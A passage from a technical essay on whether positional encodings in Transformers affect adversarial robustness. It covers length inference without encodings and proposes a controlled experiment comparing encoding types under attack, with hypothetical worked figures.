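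| Links in a graph | Whoever can add or remove links | Can still affect other parts of the model |
| Shared gradients | The server in federated learning | Image reconstruction remains possible |

A Transformer can estimate the length of its input even without a positional encoding or a causal mask. An attention head that weights all n tokens equally gives a special opening token a weight of 1/n, and the model can estimate n from that weight without knowing the order of the other tokens. Removing the encoding is therefore not a dependable defence against behaviour that depends on length.

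### The missing controlled comparison

Testing the first claim, that an encoding makes content attacks more effective, requires an experiment in which only the encoding changes. Mao and colleagues' comparison of five versions of DeiT-Ti comes closest, but it lacks repeated training runs and results on the training data. A fuller experiment would train the same network on the same data with each option in turn: no encoding, sinusoidal vectors, learned vectors, rotary encoding and a relative bias. Frozen random vectors would serve as a control.

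Each version would need several random seeds and its own tuning. The experiment should include one task where order matters and one where it does not, each run with and without a causal mask. Some of the models should have adversarial training.

All versions would face the same limit on changes to the content, but each would need an attack suited to it. Foth and colleagues could not apply standard gradient attacks to graph Transformers, because many of these models' encodings change in jumps when a link appears or disappears. They had to build smooth approximations of the encodings before they could measure the models' weaknesses. An attack that cannot handle the jumps may fail and make a fragile model look robust.

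The experiment should measure error on both training and new data, with and without the attack. Suppose the generalisation gap on clean inputs is 4 points without an encoding and 5 with one, and under attack it is 12 and 15. The encoding then adds 1 point on clean inputs and 3 under attack, so the attack has magnified its effect. If the gaps under attack were 12 and 13, the encoding would add 1 point in both conditions, and the attack would not have magnified its effect.

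A separate comparison of robust accuracy should use models with similar clean accuracy. Researchers could match them by training a larger model without an encoding, although its size could affect the result, or by stopping the more accurate model's training early. If both methods gave the same ranking, the encoding would be the more likely cause of the difference in robust accuracy.

A shared budget is less useful for testing the second claim because there is no natural way to equate moving a box on a page with changing the colour of a pixel. Those tests should instead hold the attacker's access fixed, for example by letting an outsider edit a document but not the OCR output, and then measure the damage to each model.
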